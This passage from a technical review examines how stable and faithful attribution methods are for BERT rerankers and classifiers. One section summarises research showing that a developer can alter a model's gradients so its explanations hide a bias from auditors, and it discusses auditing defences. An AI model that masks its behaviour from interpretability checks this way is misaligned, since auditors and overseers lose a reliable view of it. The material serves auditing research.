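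Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. With $d$ for the difference between a word's two ranks and $n$ for the number of words,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(2^2+1^2+1^2)}{6\times35}=0.83$$

The same two maps have an overlap of 0.5, which looks like a serious change, and a correlation of 0.83, which looks like a small one. The measures disagree because three words had nearly tied attributions, between 0.9 and 1.2, and a shift of 0.4 was enough to reorder them. The opposite can happen in a long passage. If five words out of 200 hold nearly all the attribution, the top five may be identical while the correlation is low, because the order of the other 195 is mostly noise. It makes sense to report both measures, fix $k$ in advance and give the value expected by chance.

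Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If a method's attributions before and after a synonym swap correlate at 0.5, they therefore differ about as much as attributions from different methods do.

Neither measure accounts for how far the scores moved. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes three relative measures, which divide the distance between two explanations by the distance between the corresponding inputs, internal representations or logits. The logit version suits rerankers because it penalises a map that changes when the score hardly does. Its denominator needs a minimum value, because otherwise the measure becomes enormous when the two scores are nearly equal.

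### Why gradients change when scores do not

A small change $\delta$ in the input has different effects on the score and on the gradient:

$$S(x+\delta)-S(x)\approx\nabla S(x)\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the score curves. If $\delta$ is at right angles to the gradient, the score barely changes, but $H\delta$ can still be large.

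Gradient attributions are least stable where two pieces of a piecewise linear score meet, because the gradient jumps there. Suppose a document mentions the query term twice, with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its score depends only on the stronger mention, $S=4\max(x_1,x_2)$. At $(1.00, 0.99)$ the score is 4.00 and the gradient is $(4,0)$. If a synonym raises $x_2$ to 1.01, the score rises only to 4.04, but the gradient becomes $(0,4)$ and all the attribution moves from the first mention to the second.

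Integrated gradients (IG) from a zero baseline does not reduce this instability, because after the change the second mention is stronger at every point on the path and still receives all of the attribution. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ is more stable, since its average gradient moves only from $(2.11,1.89)$ to $(1.89,2.11)$.

BERT's activation function is smooth, so the gradient of its score never jumps. But a small change in the input can switch attention from one token to another, and the gradient then changes almost as abruptly.

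### The image experiments of 2017

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed how much small input changes can alter saliency maps for image classifiers. On 512 ImageNet pictures, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale that normally runs to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, IG and DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disturb the map altered it more, and in one picture of a truck they moved the highlighted area to a cloud. IG was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

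The 30% figure overstates the damage from random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that the overall shape of the maps changed little, so nearby pixels probably replaced many of the lost ones.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" attributes the fragility of image saliency maps to curvature and the number of inputs. In a one-layer network, a small shift of every input in the worst direction changes the gradient by an amount that grows with the number of inputs, which is very large for BERT. But someone editing text can only swap whole tokens, which moves the embeddings much further than the small shifts used on images. The image results therefore show that curvature can make saliency maps unstable, but not how often an ordinary synonym changes a reranker's map.

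In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's bias to cancel it, so the model's output stayed the same. For example, $2x+1$ gives 7 at $x=3$. If all inputs rise by 10 and the bias becomes −19, the output at $x=13$ is still 7. The slope is 2 in both cases, but gradient × input rises from 6 to 26.

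On handwritten digits, plain gradients gave identical maps for the original and the shifted network, while gradient × input gave different ones. Integrated gradients (IG) changed with a zero baseline but not with a black image, because the black image shifted along with the data. When the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, IG changed with both baselines. IG cannot change if the baseline receives exactly the same shift as the input, so these results are evidence against careless baseline choices more than against IG.

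BERT's attributions can also change when its scores do not. Adding a vector $c$ to every word vector and subtracting it from every position vector leaves their sums unchanged, and therefore every score. But gradient × input at a word vector changes by $c\cdot g_i$, where $g_i$ is the token's gradient. IG also changes if the baseline is zero word vectors, but not if it is PAD tokens, because PAD's word vector shifts by $c$ too. This is a good reason to prefer the PAD baseline.

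*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) later attributed both sets of failures to the networks' lack of robustness and argued that better explanation methods would not be enough. Ghorbani and colleagues had already said something similar, that the maps correctly reflect the network's sensitivity at both inputs and the network itself is fragile.

### Retraining with another seed

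Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran the seed test on four BERT-family encoders and four datasets. They trained each classifier twice from the same pretrained encoder, changing only the random starting values of the layers on top. On texts where both versions predicted the same label, they compared the top 25% of tokens by attribution. The Jaccard overlap averaged 68 out of 100 for plain gradients, 67 for SmoothGrad, 65 for KernelSHAP and 56 for IG. Randomly chosen tokens would overlap by about 14. IG's overlap ranged from 35 to 82 depending on the encoder and dataset.

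The two versions must compute different functions that mostly choose the same labels, although Zafar and colleagues call them functionally equivalent. If they gave the same output for every input, their gradients and IG maps would also be the same. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause, since a review may contain several words of praise and each version may rely on different ones.

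*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a machine-checked proof that when two features are interchangeable, no ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across training runs. Equally good models can rank the two features in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking has to flip between runs, in the worst case half the time. Averaging attributions over at least 25 models brings the flips below 1% but reports such features as tied. Most of the paper's evidence comes from tabular data rather than text, and an average over 25 rerankers doesn't explain the individual reranker that ordered the documents.

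Attributions tend to be more stable for larger units of text. *More Than Words* (2021) found that sentence attributions mostly agreed better than token attributions across initialisations. For SHAP on a BERT classifier of film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which studies route-planning models, found that gradient maps from different seeds agreed on the top item only about half the time but usually agreed better on broad groups of features. Part of this gain comes from having fewer units to rank, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

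To study what makes maps vary, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models per task that differed only in seed. They kept those with equal accuracy and correlated each model's LRP map with the average map of the others. When the name "John" marked one class and "James" the other, the correlation was close to 1. It fell to about 0.7 for the second class when they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked that class.

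Non-relevant documents may behave like that second class, since their common feature is the lack of a good match. If so, their maps should vary more between training runs than those of relevant documents.

### Unstable but faithful, stable but useless

A saliency map that changes may be correct both before and after the change. In the scorer that uses the stronger of two mentions, the gradient correctly identifies which mention the score responds to in both cases. But it is a poor guide to how much each mention matters. Deleting the stronger mention lowers the score by only 0.04 points in either case, because the scorer then uses the other one. When a map changes, it is therefore sensible to check whether the effect of a deletion changes with it. Models from two training runs can rely on different evidence, in which case identical maps would be suspicious.

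A map that never changes is stable but useless, and some methods can come close to producing one. When Sengupta and colleagues repeated or paraphrased parts of a prompt, a method that removes one part at a time had the highest rank correlation, 0.81. In one example, it gave 92% of the attribution to the question, which every answer needs. They also argue that attention looks stable because it spreads credit over repeated text. The argument is sound, but it also gives them an excuse for their own method's correlation of only 0.31. The query in a reranker corresponds to the question, so a map with most of its weight on the query words would hardly change if someone paraphrased the document.

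Zafar and colleagues also found that a less stable method can be at least as faithful as a more stable one. IG was the least stable of the four methods they tested, but removing its top words changed the prediction at least as soon as removing the top words from plain gradients in all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, use a looser measure, the average similarity between SHAP values for different texts with the same label, computed on BERT-family sentiment classifiers. Two reviews can be positive for different reasons, so a low score may be what a faithful method should produce.

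### Models with altered gradients

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can deliberately alter a text model's gradients while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. The altered BERT models gave the same label as the originals for 99% of sentiment examples and 98% of examples in a test of whether one sentence implies another.

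In the sentiment model, the alteration raised the share of examples in which the first word had the highest plain-gradient attribution from 8.3% to 99.5%. SmoothGrad did no better. For IG, the share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, but a second version of the alteration raised it to 47.8%. Wang and colleagues also altered a classifier that relied on gender to tell surgeons from physicians. Afterwards, plain gradients gave pronouns such as "she" less than the average attribution, which hid the bias, but IG still revealed it.

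A company with an interest in the result could alter its reranker to produce misleading gradients, so an auditor can't treat those gradients as independent evidence. A stability test doesn't protect against this, because a map that always highlights the first word is perfectly stable. Inspecting the weights may not reveal the alteration either. Retraining might remove it, but would also change the model, so the auditor couldn't tell whether a new map differed because the deception was gone or because the reranker had changed.

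Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. They expect that altered gradients will not affect methods that need only the model's outputs, although other researchers have found separate ways to mislead two such methods, LIME and SHAP. The safest evidence comes from the reranker's scores. An auditor who suspects that a reranker favours one brand can swap brand names in otherwise identical documents and compare the scores. The auditor should also check that the model they received gives the same scores as the one in use.

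Wang and colleagues did not test rerankers. Such an alteration might be harder to hide in a reranker, because small changes in the output that leave a classifier's label the same would reorder documents with nearly equal scores.

### How consistent are a ranker's rationales?

No published test seems to check whether a cross-encoder's gradient maps stay the same under paraphrase or retraining. Fernando and colleagues varied only the baseline, and their rankers predate BERT. *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers* (Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2024) provides the nearest evaluation framework for retrieval. It selects pieces of text as rationales by hiding parts of a document and measuring how much the score changes.

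The first measure, Mean Rank Correlation (MRC), compares a ranker's original order of its top results with the order it produces when each document is cut down to its rationales. MRC is Kendall's tau between the two orders, averaged over queries. The second, Mean Explanation Relevance (MER), compares each rationale with the passages in the document that human assessors judged relevant, and takes the highest similarity.

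The table covers the top ten results for 54 TREC Deep Learning queries. Each rationale was one sentence, except in the word-window column, where each passage had six five-word windows. ColBERT encodes query and document separately but keeps a vector for every token, while TCT-ColBERT compares one vector per text. MonoT5 and MonoElectra are cross-encoders.

| Model | Passages: nDCG@10 | Passages: MRC, sentence | Passages: MRC, word windows | Documents: MRC | Documents: MER |
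|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.491 | 0.400 | 0.303 | 0.166 | 0.202 |
| ColBERT | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.279 | 0.206 | 0.185 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.690 | 0.294 | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.207 |
| MonoT5 | 0.713 | 0.348 | 0.184 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| MonoElectra | 0.746 | 0.417 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.196 |

MonoElectra ranked passages best, but ColBERT had the most consistent rationales of the neural models on passages. On long documents, MonoElectra's rationales were the most consistent. Across individual queries, MRC was only weakly related to ranking quality. Pandian and colleagues conclude that the most accurate ranker is not necessarily the easiest to explain.

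MRC is closer to a test of sufficiency than of stability, because it measures whether a small part of the text is enough to reproduce the ranking. It is also hard to interpret. Even BM25, which needs no separate explanation method, never has an MRC above 0.40. Cutting a passage to one sentence discards some matching words and changes the text's length, which can reorder the results even if the rationale was the best sentence available. MRC also tends to rise as the rationales get longer, because the shortened text approaches the full one.

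MER measures plausibility, since it increases when rationales agree with human assessors. A document without a relevant passage adds nothing to the average, so a ranker can raise its MER by retrieving more relevant documents without choosing better rationales. The five values also differ by at most 0.022, a small difference for distinguishing rankers on 54 queries.

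## Testing the attributions by deleting words

A saliency map can highlight the wrong words even if it stays stable under paraphrasing and retraining. The obvious check is to delete the highlighted words, rescore the document and see whether the score falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) observed in *ERASER* that most automatic tests of faithfulness for text models work this way. For one query and one document, the test has five steps.

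1. Record the relevance score and compute the saliency map.
2. Sort the words by attribution, from highest to lowest.
3. Delete the top few per cent and rescore. Then put them back, delete all the other words instead, and rescore again.
4. Repeat step 3 with the same number of randomly chosen words, several times, and average the results.
5. Repeat everything for several percentages and many queries.

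Step 4 is the control, because deleting any ten words damages a passage. A fall in score is evidence for the saliency map only if it is larger than the fall from random deletions.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Let $S(x)$ be the score of the full input, $R$ the set of highlighted words, $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them and $x_R$ the input with nothing else. The two standard measures are

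$$\text{comprehensiveness}=S(x)-S(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=S(x)-S(x_R)$$

A good map has high comprehensiveness, because the score depends on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone keep the score high. Despite the name, a lower sufficiency value means that the words are more nearly sufficient. DeYoung and colleagues defined both measures for the probability of the predicted class and averaged them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For a reranker, the log-odds is a better choice than the probability, for the reasons given earlier.

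The two measures can disagree about the same method. Plain gradients had higher comprehensiveness than a random order of words on all seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues used, but their sufficiency was no better than random on three of the seven.

Both measures use only the order of the words. Infidelity also tests the sizes of the attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

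$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi-[S(x)-S(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, and $\Phi$ is an explanation with one number per input dimension. The product $I\cdot\Phi$ is the fall in score that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets hold the actual fall. If the changes delete sets of words and the attributions $A_i$ are in points of the score, as with IG, the formula becomes

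$$\mathbb E_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in R}A_i-[S(x)-S(x_{\setminus R})]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better, but the score depends heavily on which input changes the tester samples. Yeh and colleagues prove that different choices make different explanations optimal. When the changes are tiny and affect one input at a time, the plain gradient is best. When they set one input at a time to zero, the best explanation gives the effect of each removal. For a certain mixture of larger removals, Shapley values are best. If the only change replaces the whole input with the baseline, every method with completeness has exactly zero infidelity. IG would therefore pass this last test even if it divided the total badly among the words, so an infidelity score means little unless the tester reports which changes produced it.

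### Deleting one word and deleting two

The result of a deletion test can depend on how many words are deleted. Take the toy scorer $4\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ with two full mentions of the query term. IG gives each mention 2, and gradient × input gives each 0. Deleting one mention leaves the score at 4, which matches gradient × input, but deleting both lowers it to 0, which matches IG's total of 4.

| Deletion | Actual fall | Fall predicted by IG | Squared error | Fall predicted by gradient × input | Squared error |
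|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mention | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both mentions | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

A tester who deletes one word at a time would reject the IG map and accept the blank one, but deleting both words together would lead to the opposite conclusion. No pair of attributions can pass both tests, because the first test requires each attribution to be 0 and the second requires them to sum to 4.

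Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree in the same way. If $R$ contains only the top word of the IG map, comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for a word that has no effect on the score. One mention alone keeps the full score, so sufficiency is also 0, which for that metric is a perfect result. Testers can avoid part of the problem by deleting all occurrences of a word, but a neural reranker may also treat "jab" and "vaccine" as substitutes, and nobody knows all such groups in advance.

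### Measures that follow the ranking

A document's score can fall without changing the ranking. In the shingles example, suppose deleting a query word subtracts exactly that word's attribution from each document's score. Deleting "shingles" lowers A's score by 3.0 but leaves its margin over B at 1.0. Deleting "schedule" lowers A's score by 0.5 but leaves the two documents tied.

The change in the margin between two documents' scores is the right measure for a saliency map that explains why document A outranked document B. When the tester deletes words from A, this change equals the fall in A's score. The exception is a listwise prompt, where the deletion can also change B's score, so the tester has to rescore both documents.

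A stricter test is whether deleting words makes the two documents swap places. The result is easy to explain to a user, but it depends on how far apart the documents' scores were before the deletion. In the chair-yoga ranking, five pages score within 0.08 of each other, so almost any deletion may reorder them. If the margin were 5, perhaps no deletion would. Swap rates are therefore informative only when compared with the rates for random deletions in pairs with similar margins.

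For a whole list, one can measure the change in nDCG@10. If a query has a single relevant document at rank $r$, nDCG@10 is $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if $r \le 10$ and zero otherwise. Moving that document from first to second place lowers nDCG@10 by 0.37, moving it from tenth to eleventh lowers it by 0.29, and swapping two irrelevant documents does not change it.

nDCG@10 can mislead as a test of faithfulness because it compares the ranking with human judgements. Suppose a reranker puts a useless page first because of the "10" in its title. A faithful saliency map would highlight the "10", but deleting it would raise nDCG@10. A faithfulness test should instead compare the new order with the reranker's original order, using Kendall's tau or an nDCG computed from the reranker's scores, as RankSHAP does.

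### Integrated gradients on a BERT reranker

The most direct deletion test of IG on a reranker is in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2021). The paper compares IG, LIME and random deletion with its preferred method, an information bottleneck. The test used BERT-large, trained on MS MARCO, and covered all 6,980 queries in the development set.

The bottleneck method adds noise to the token vectors inside the network and learns how much each can take before the prediction suffers. After a chosen layer, it replaces the layer's output $X$ with

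$$T=\mu\odot X+(1-\mu)\odot\epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has the same mean and variance as $X$. Each entry of $\mu$ lies between 0, where only noise gets through, and 1, where the original value does. The method adjusts $\mu$ to minimise

$$L=L_{CE}+\beta\,I(X;T)$$

The first term penalises damage to the prediction. The second penalises an upper bound on the information about $X$ that remains in $T$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. A token's attribution is the amount of information that remains at its position. One map takes ten training steps with ten noise samples each, which is comparable in computation to IG with 100 steps. The attributions have no sign.

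Jiang and colleagues deleted the tokens that each method rated highest, except CLS and SEP, and measured how much the probability fell. The table gives the absolute fall after the first deletion, which seems to have removed 11% of the tokens, or about nine.

| Method | Fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 |
| LIME | 0.043 |
| IG | 0.265 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.565 |

Deleting tokens in IG's order caused about twice the fall of random deletion, so the order contains information about which tokens this reranker needs. It was far from the best available order, since deleting a different set of equally many tokens caused more than twice the fall that IG's order did. The result also doesn't show whether the sizes of the attributions are right. IG depends on its baseline, which Jiang and colleagues don't specify, so a different baseline might have narrowed or widened the gap.

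The bottleneck had two possible advantages. It learns from the model's response to noise, so its objective is closer to the test than IG's is. The test also allowed query tokens to be deleted, and the queries in a sample of 1,000 averaged 9.2 tokens, about as many as the first cut removed. A method that favoured query words could therefore have erased most of the query. It's unclear how much that would matter, because in the monoBERT padding experiment described earlier, the model stayed confident when padding replaced the query. A control that deletes the query first would measure the effect.

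LIME did much worse than random deletion. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its heavy use of memory may have reduced its quality. If that left it with too few altered texts, its weights would be noisy, but purely noisy weights should do about as well as random deletion. LIME must have systematically favoured tokens that had little effect on the model's output, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Other experiments suggest that the problem lay in this particular use of LIME. In *ERASER*, LIME beat random order on both measures on all seven datasets. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found that LIME did much better than IG. They typically allowed each method 1,000 passes through a BERT classifier per explanation. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME had a comprehensiveness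 of 52.0 percentage points and IG had 16.8. LIME also did better on the other four datasets in the comparison, and on sufficiency. The order of IG and LIME on one model evidently does not reliably predict their order on another.

Hase and colleagues also tried a method with no theory behind it, which draws many random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the evaluation measure. It beat IG on both measures on all five datasets. This shows how far IG's scores could be improved, but because the search optimises the measure, its own scores aren't independent evidence that it is faithful.

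### How much of a top passage can go

Jiang and colleagues also measured how deleting tokens affected ranking. They deleted the tokens that the bottleneck rated *lowest* from the top-ranked passage until it fell to second place, leaving the other passages unchanged. This took an average of 18.5 tokens, or 22.5% of the passage. When they could also delete query tokens, it took an average of only 8.9 tokens, or 10.4% of the query and passage combined.

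They see this as a sign of robustness, because BERT gives many passages scores close to the maximum and a small fall could be enough to lose first place. That is fair, but the test had no random control, and deleting a random 22.5% of the passage might have been nearly as harmless. More than three-quarters of the passage also remained, so the result is far from showing that a few highlighted words are sufficient. The test used the bottleneck's attributions, so it doesn't support IG.

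Shortening every passage hurt the ranking more. With 90% of each passage left, the mean reciprocal rank of the relevant passage averaged 0.311, against 0.411 for full passages. The best variant reached 0.392, so the choice of tokens to delete matters a good deal. When all the candidates lose words, each deletion can move the relevant passage down or an irrelevant one up.

Deleting a word also moves the words after it forward, and this reranker is sensitive to position. Reversing the order of the sentences without removing any words lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.411 to 0.332. Part of any drop after a deletion may therefore come from the shift. Masking a word in place avoids the shift.

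Another result indirectly supports the bottleneck. Jiang and colleagues measured how many words the query and passage shared at each of the top 50 ranks. The overlap fell further down the ranking, with a correlation of −0.98 for the 20 tokens with the highest attributions and −0.71 for the full texts. The stronger correlation for the selected tokens could be partly because the selection ignores the varying amounts of other text in the passages.

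### Keeping the best query words, and rewriting the query

Garouani and Mothe (2026), in *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*, tested attributions on whole rankings. They used two first-stage retrievers, TCT-ColBERT and SPLADE, so the results apply to rerankers only by analogy. SPLADE represents each text as a weighted list of vocabulary terms. For each query, they ran IG on the scores of the top five documents and averaged each query word's attributions across those documents.

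They then searched again with three new versions of each query. The first kept only the words whose attribution was above the query's average. A language model, Mistral 7B, wrote the second using the query without attributions. For the third, they also gave the model every word's attribution and told it to preserve the words with high attributions and clarify those with low ones. The table gives nDCG@10.

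| Collection and retriever | Original query | Top words only | Rewritten without attributions | Rewritten with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, SPLADE | 0.677 | 0.309 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| NFCorpus, SPLADE | 0.335 | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.364 |
| FiQA, SPLADE | 0.341 | 0.244 | 0.288 | 0.337 |
| SciFact, TCT-ColBERT | 0.577 | 0.066 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| NFCorpus, TCT-ColBERT | 0.390 | 0.228 | 0.339 | 0.394 |
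| FiQA, TCT-ColBERT | 0.356 | 0.192 | 0.324 | 0.366 |

The 0.577 looks like a copying error, because its column matches mean average precision, a different measure, at every cut-off. The gain in that row is therefore uncertain. Guided rewriting did slightly worse than the original query on FiQA with SPLADE, although Garouani and Mothe describe its improvement as consistent.

The second column of figures is a sufficiency test, and the attributions fail it badly. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, SPLADE lost more than half its nDCG@10. This can happen even when every attribution is correct, because averaging over documents can cancel the attributions of the one word that separates them, as in the shingles example. The rule then drops that word, and the short query that remains contains only what the top documents share, so it matches many other documents equally well.

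The rule can also delete most of a query. In "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" has an attribution of 0.648 and "chicken" 0.217, which raises the average so much that all the other words are deleted. Garouani and Mothe report no control that keeps the same number of random words. Queries shortened that way might have done even worse, and the attributions would then have passed the test as a relative ranking of the words.

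Rewriting a query requires much less of the attributions than deleting words does. The language model has the whole query and its own knowledge of the subject, so the attributions only have to influence it slightly. For the nuggets query, it produced "What are the ingredients in chicken nuggets?", which turns four words with almost no attribution into a clearer request. A low attribution can be useful here because it can identify a word that matters to the user but that the retriever has barely used.

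The guided prompt improved the result from 0.660 to 0.696, but this doesn't show that the attributions were faithful, because any scores that marked the main nouns might have helped as much. Giving the language model shuffled scores, or scores from a different retriever, would test this.

### Deleted text is unlike training text

The standard objection to all these tests, raised earlier, is that the score could fall because the damaged text is strange rather than because those words are missing.

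Hase and colleagues think this needs a better argument. They say the cause is clear for one fixed model, since removing the words changed the output. The problem, in their view, is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then tests it by replacing the word with MASK, the artificial token that hides words in pretraining. The sentiment training never included MASK, so the output for it depends largely on the random seed and other settings. Any importance computed from that output therefore depends on them too.

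The size of the problem depends on how the tester removes a word. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten seeds each on two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five different ways. The two methods that preserved accuracy best were hiding tokens from the attention layers and replacing them with MASK. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than MASK, and cutting tokens out of the text was up to 4.72 points worse than hiding them. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy only roughly indicates how familiar an input is to the model, but every method removed the same tokens, so the differences come from how they were removed.

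Their remedy was to train on damaged inputs as well, by adding a copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points. For the random search described above, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24 points, apparently because deletions that drive a model's confidence to zero are easier to find when the model has not been trained on such inputs. IG's sufficiency improved on all five datasets, but LIME still scored better.

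The unchanged label is a problem for a reranker because a passage would still count as relevant after its answer has been deleted. Training on many of these passages could teach the model to score fragments highly. The retrained reranker is also a different model from the one that produced the ranking, so the remedy suits developers who can plan for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the same idea from the start. Its 8-billion-parameter model learns by reconstructing masked text, so a masked position is a normal input that means "no information here".

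Someone who has only the trained reranker can replace words instead of deleting them, as in the alignment tests described earlier. Replacing "shingles" with "measles" keeps the passage readable, but the result measures the difference between two diseases and is weaker evidence about the effect of naming no disease.

### The replacement can decide the winner

Even if all replacements were equally familiar to the model, the choice of replacement would still affect which attribution method scored best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures and varied only the values that replaced the deleted pixels. The ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement.

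Even for a linear model, the best attribution method provably depends on how the test deletes inputs. If deleted inputs become zero, then gradient × input, IG and occlusion (which removes one part at a time) all give the best possible order. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. Take the score $x_1+3x_2$ at $(5,1)$. Setting the first input to zero lowers the score by 5, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 raises the score by an average of 0.5 through the first input and 1.5 through the second. The two tests therefore rank the inputs in opposite orders, although each correctly measures the effect of its own change.

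A similar risk arises for a reranker when IG uses a PAD baseline and the deletion test also replaces words with PAD. This test is fair for claims about PAD, but biased for comparing IG with a method that doesn't use PAD.

Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off, since replacements that removed more information pushed the pictures further from the training data. The problem was worse when they started from an empty picture and restored the most important pixels, the image counterpart of sufficiency. About 80% of that score came from inputs far from the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from inputs closer to it. Sufficiency for text probably has the same weakness, since keeping 5% of an 80-token passage leaves only four tokens.

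Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, compared candidate replacements before using them. They replaced random parts of the input to models that read scanned documents and measured how far each model's performance fell. They then tested 13 attribution methods with 17 measures. Occlusion was the most faithful overall, which is partly to be expected because occlusion and many of the tests both measure the effect of replacing parts of the input. The researchers judged the infidelity measure unreliable when noise is added to the baseline.

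### Retraining answers another question

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes training a new model on the damaged data, so that damaged inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model being tested. The procedure, called remove-and-retrain, computes a saliency map for every training and test example, removes the top-rated inputs from each example, trains a model from scratch and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates better maps. The study repeats the training five times for every method and level of removal to reduce the effect of chance.

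The new model is trained without the removed words, so it can learn to use whatever is left. For the hypothetical reranker that relied on numerals in titles, a faithful map highlights the numerals. After their removal, a new reranker would learn from "yoga" and "chair" and might rank as well as before or better, and the test would count the faithful map as a failure. Two redundant mentions cause a similar problem, because accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Remove-and-retrain measures which words hold information needed for the task, whereas a saliency map is supposed to show which words the original model used.

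*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a map can score better after losing information about the model. In its example, the input is two coin tosses and the label is the first toss. The original map points to whichever toss the model relies on. A processing step then makes every map point to the first toss. The processed map no longer depends on the model, but it scores better because removing the first toss always removes the information that determines the label.

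Blurring the maps is usually enough to improve the result. On three image datasets, a Gaussian blur did so in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. A blur doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues trace the gain to the shape of the removed region. On a dataset of bird pictures, the retrained model had 71% accuracy after half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was removed.

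In deletion tests on text, deleting a whole sentence probably does different damage from deleting the same number of scattered words. If a saliency map highlights a continuous phrase, the random control should delete continuous phrases too.

### Three measures, three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of the three main measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses one input with four features, which we can think of as a four-word document with a score of 20. Deleting a single word lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the word. In this example, infidelity uses only these single-word deletions, and the other two measures use each explanation's top two words.

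| Map | Attributions | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first map perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single word but is the worst on the other two measures. Its top words score only 1 out of 20 without the rest, so they have little effect on their own. The second map's top words score highest on their own, at 7. The third map highlights two words whose deletion lowers the score by 2 and 1 separately but by 19 together, because they are largely substitutes for each other, like the two mentions in the toy scorer.

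Adding a word never lowers the score of the scorer in this proof, so the disagreement doesn't depend on a bizarre model. The proof shows that such reversals exist but doesn't estimate how often they occur with real rerankers.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no measure is correct in general, because the same saliency map can be interpreted in different ways. It can mean that the score would change by certain amounts, that the score depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough to support the score. They advise first deciding which meaning is intended, based on the explanation's purpose and any rules that apply to it, and then choosing a measure to match.

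Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing add 4 points of risk only in combination, while two other factors add 3 and 2.5 points independently. Shapley values split the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the other two factors. But correcting either of the first two would help the applicant most. If the purpose is to direct applicants to errors in their records, there is a good argument for measuring the effect of changing one factor at a time, though Shanklin and colleagues don't make it the rule. This measure would miss a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad, if both are bad.

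A reranker's heat map can be used to support different claims, and each needs a different test. If the map is meant to show that "vaccine" contributed two points to the score, the relevant test is infidelity, with deletions that match the baseline. An editor who asks which words keep a page above its rival needs comprehensiveness, measured on the difference between the two pages' scores. A search engine that shows a highlighted extract as grounds for the ranking needs sufficiency. Evaluators have to decide which claim they are testing before they choose the test. Otherwise, with three measures, five ways of removing a word and any number of words to remove, they could find a favourable result for almost any map.

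## Testing against randomised models and known mechanisms

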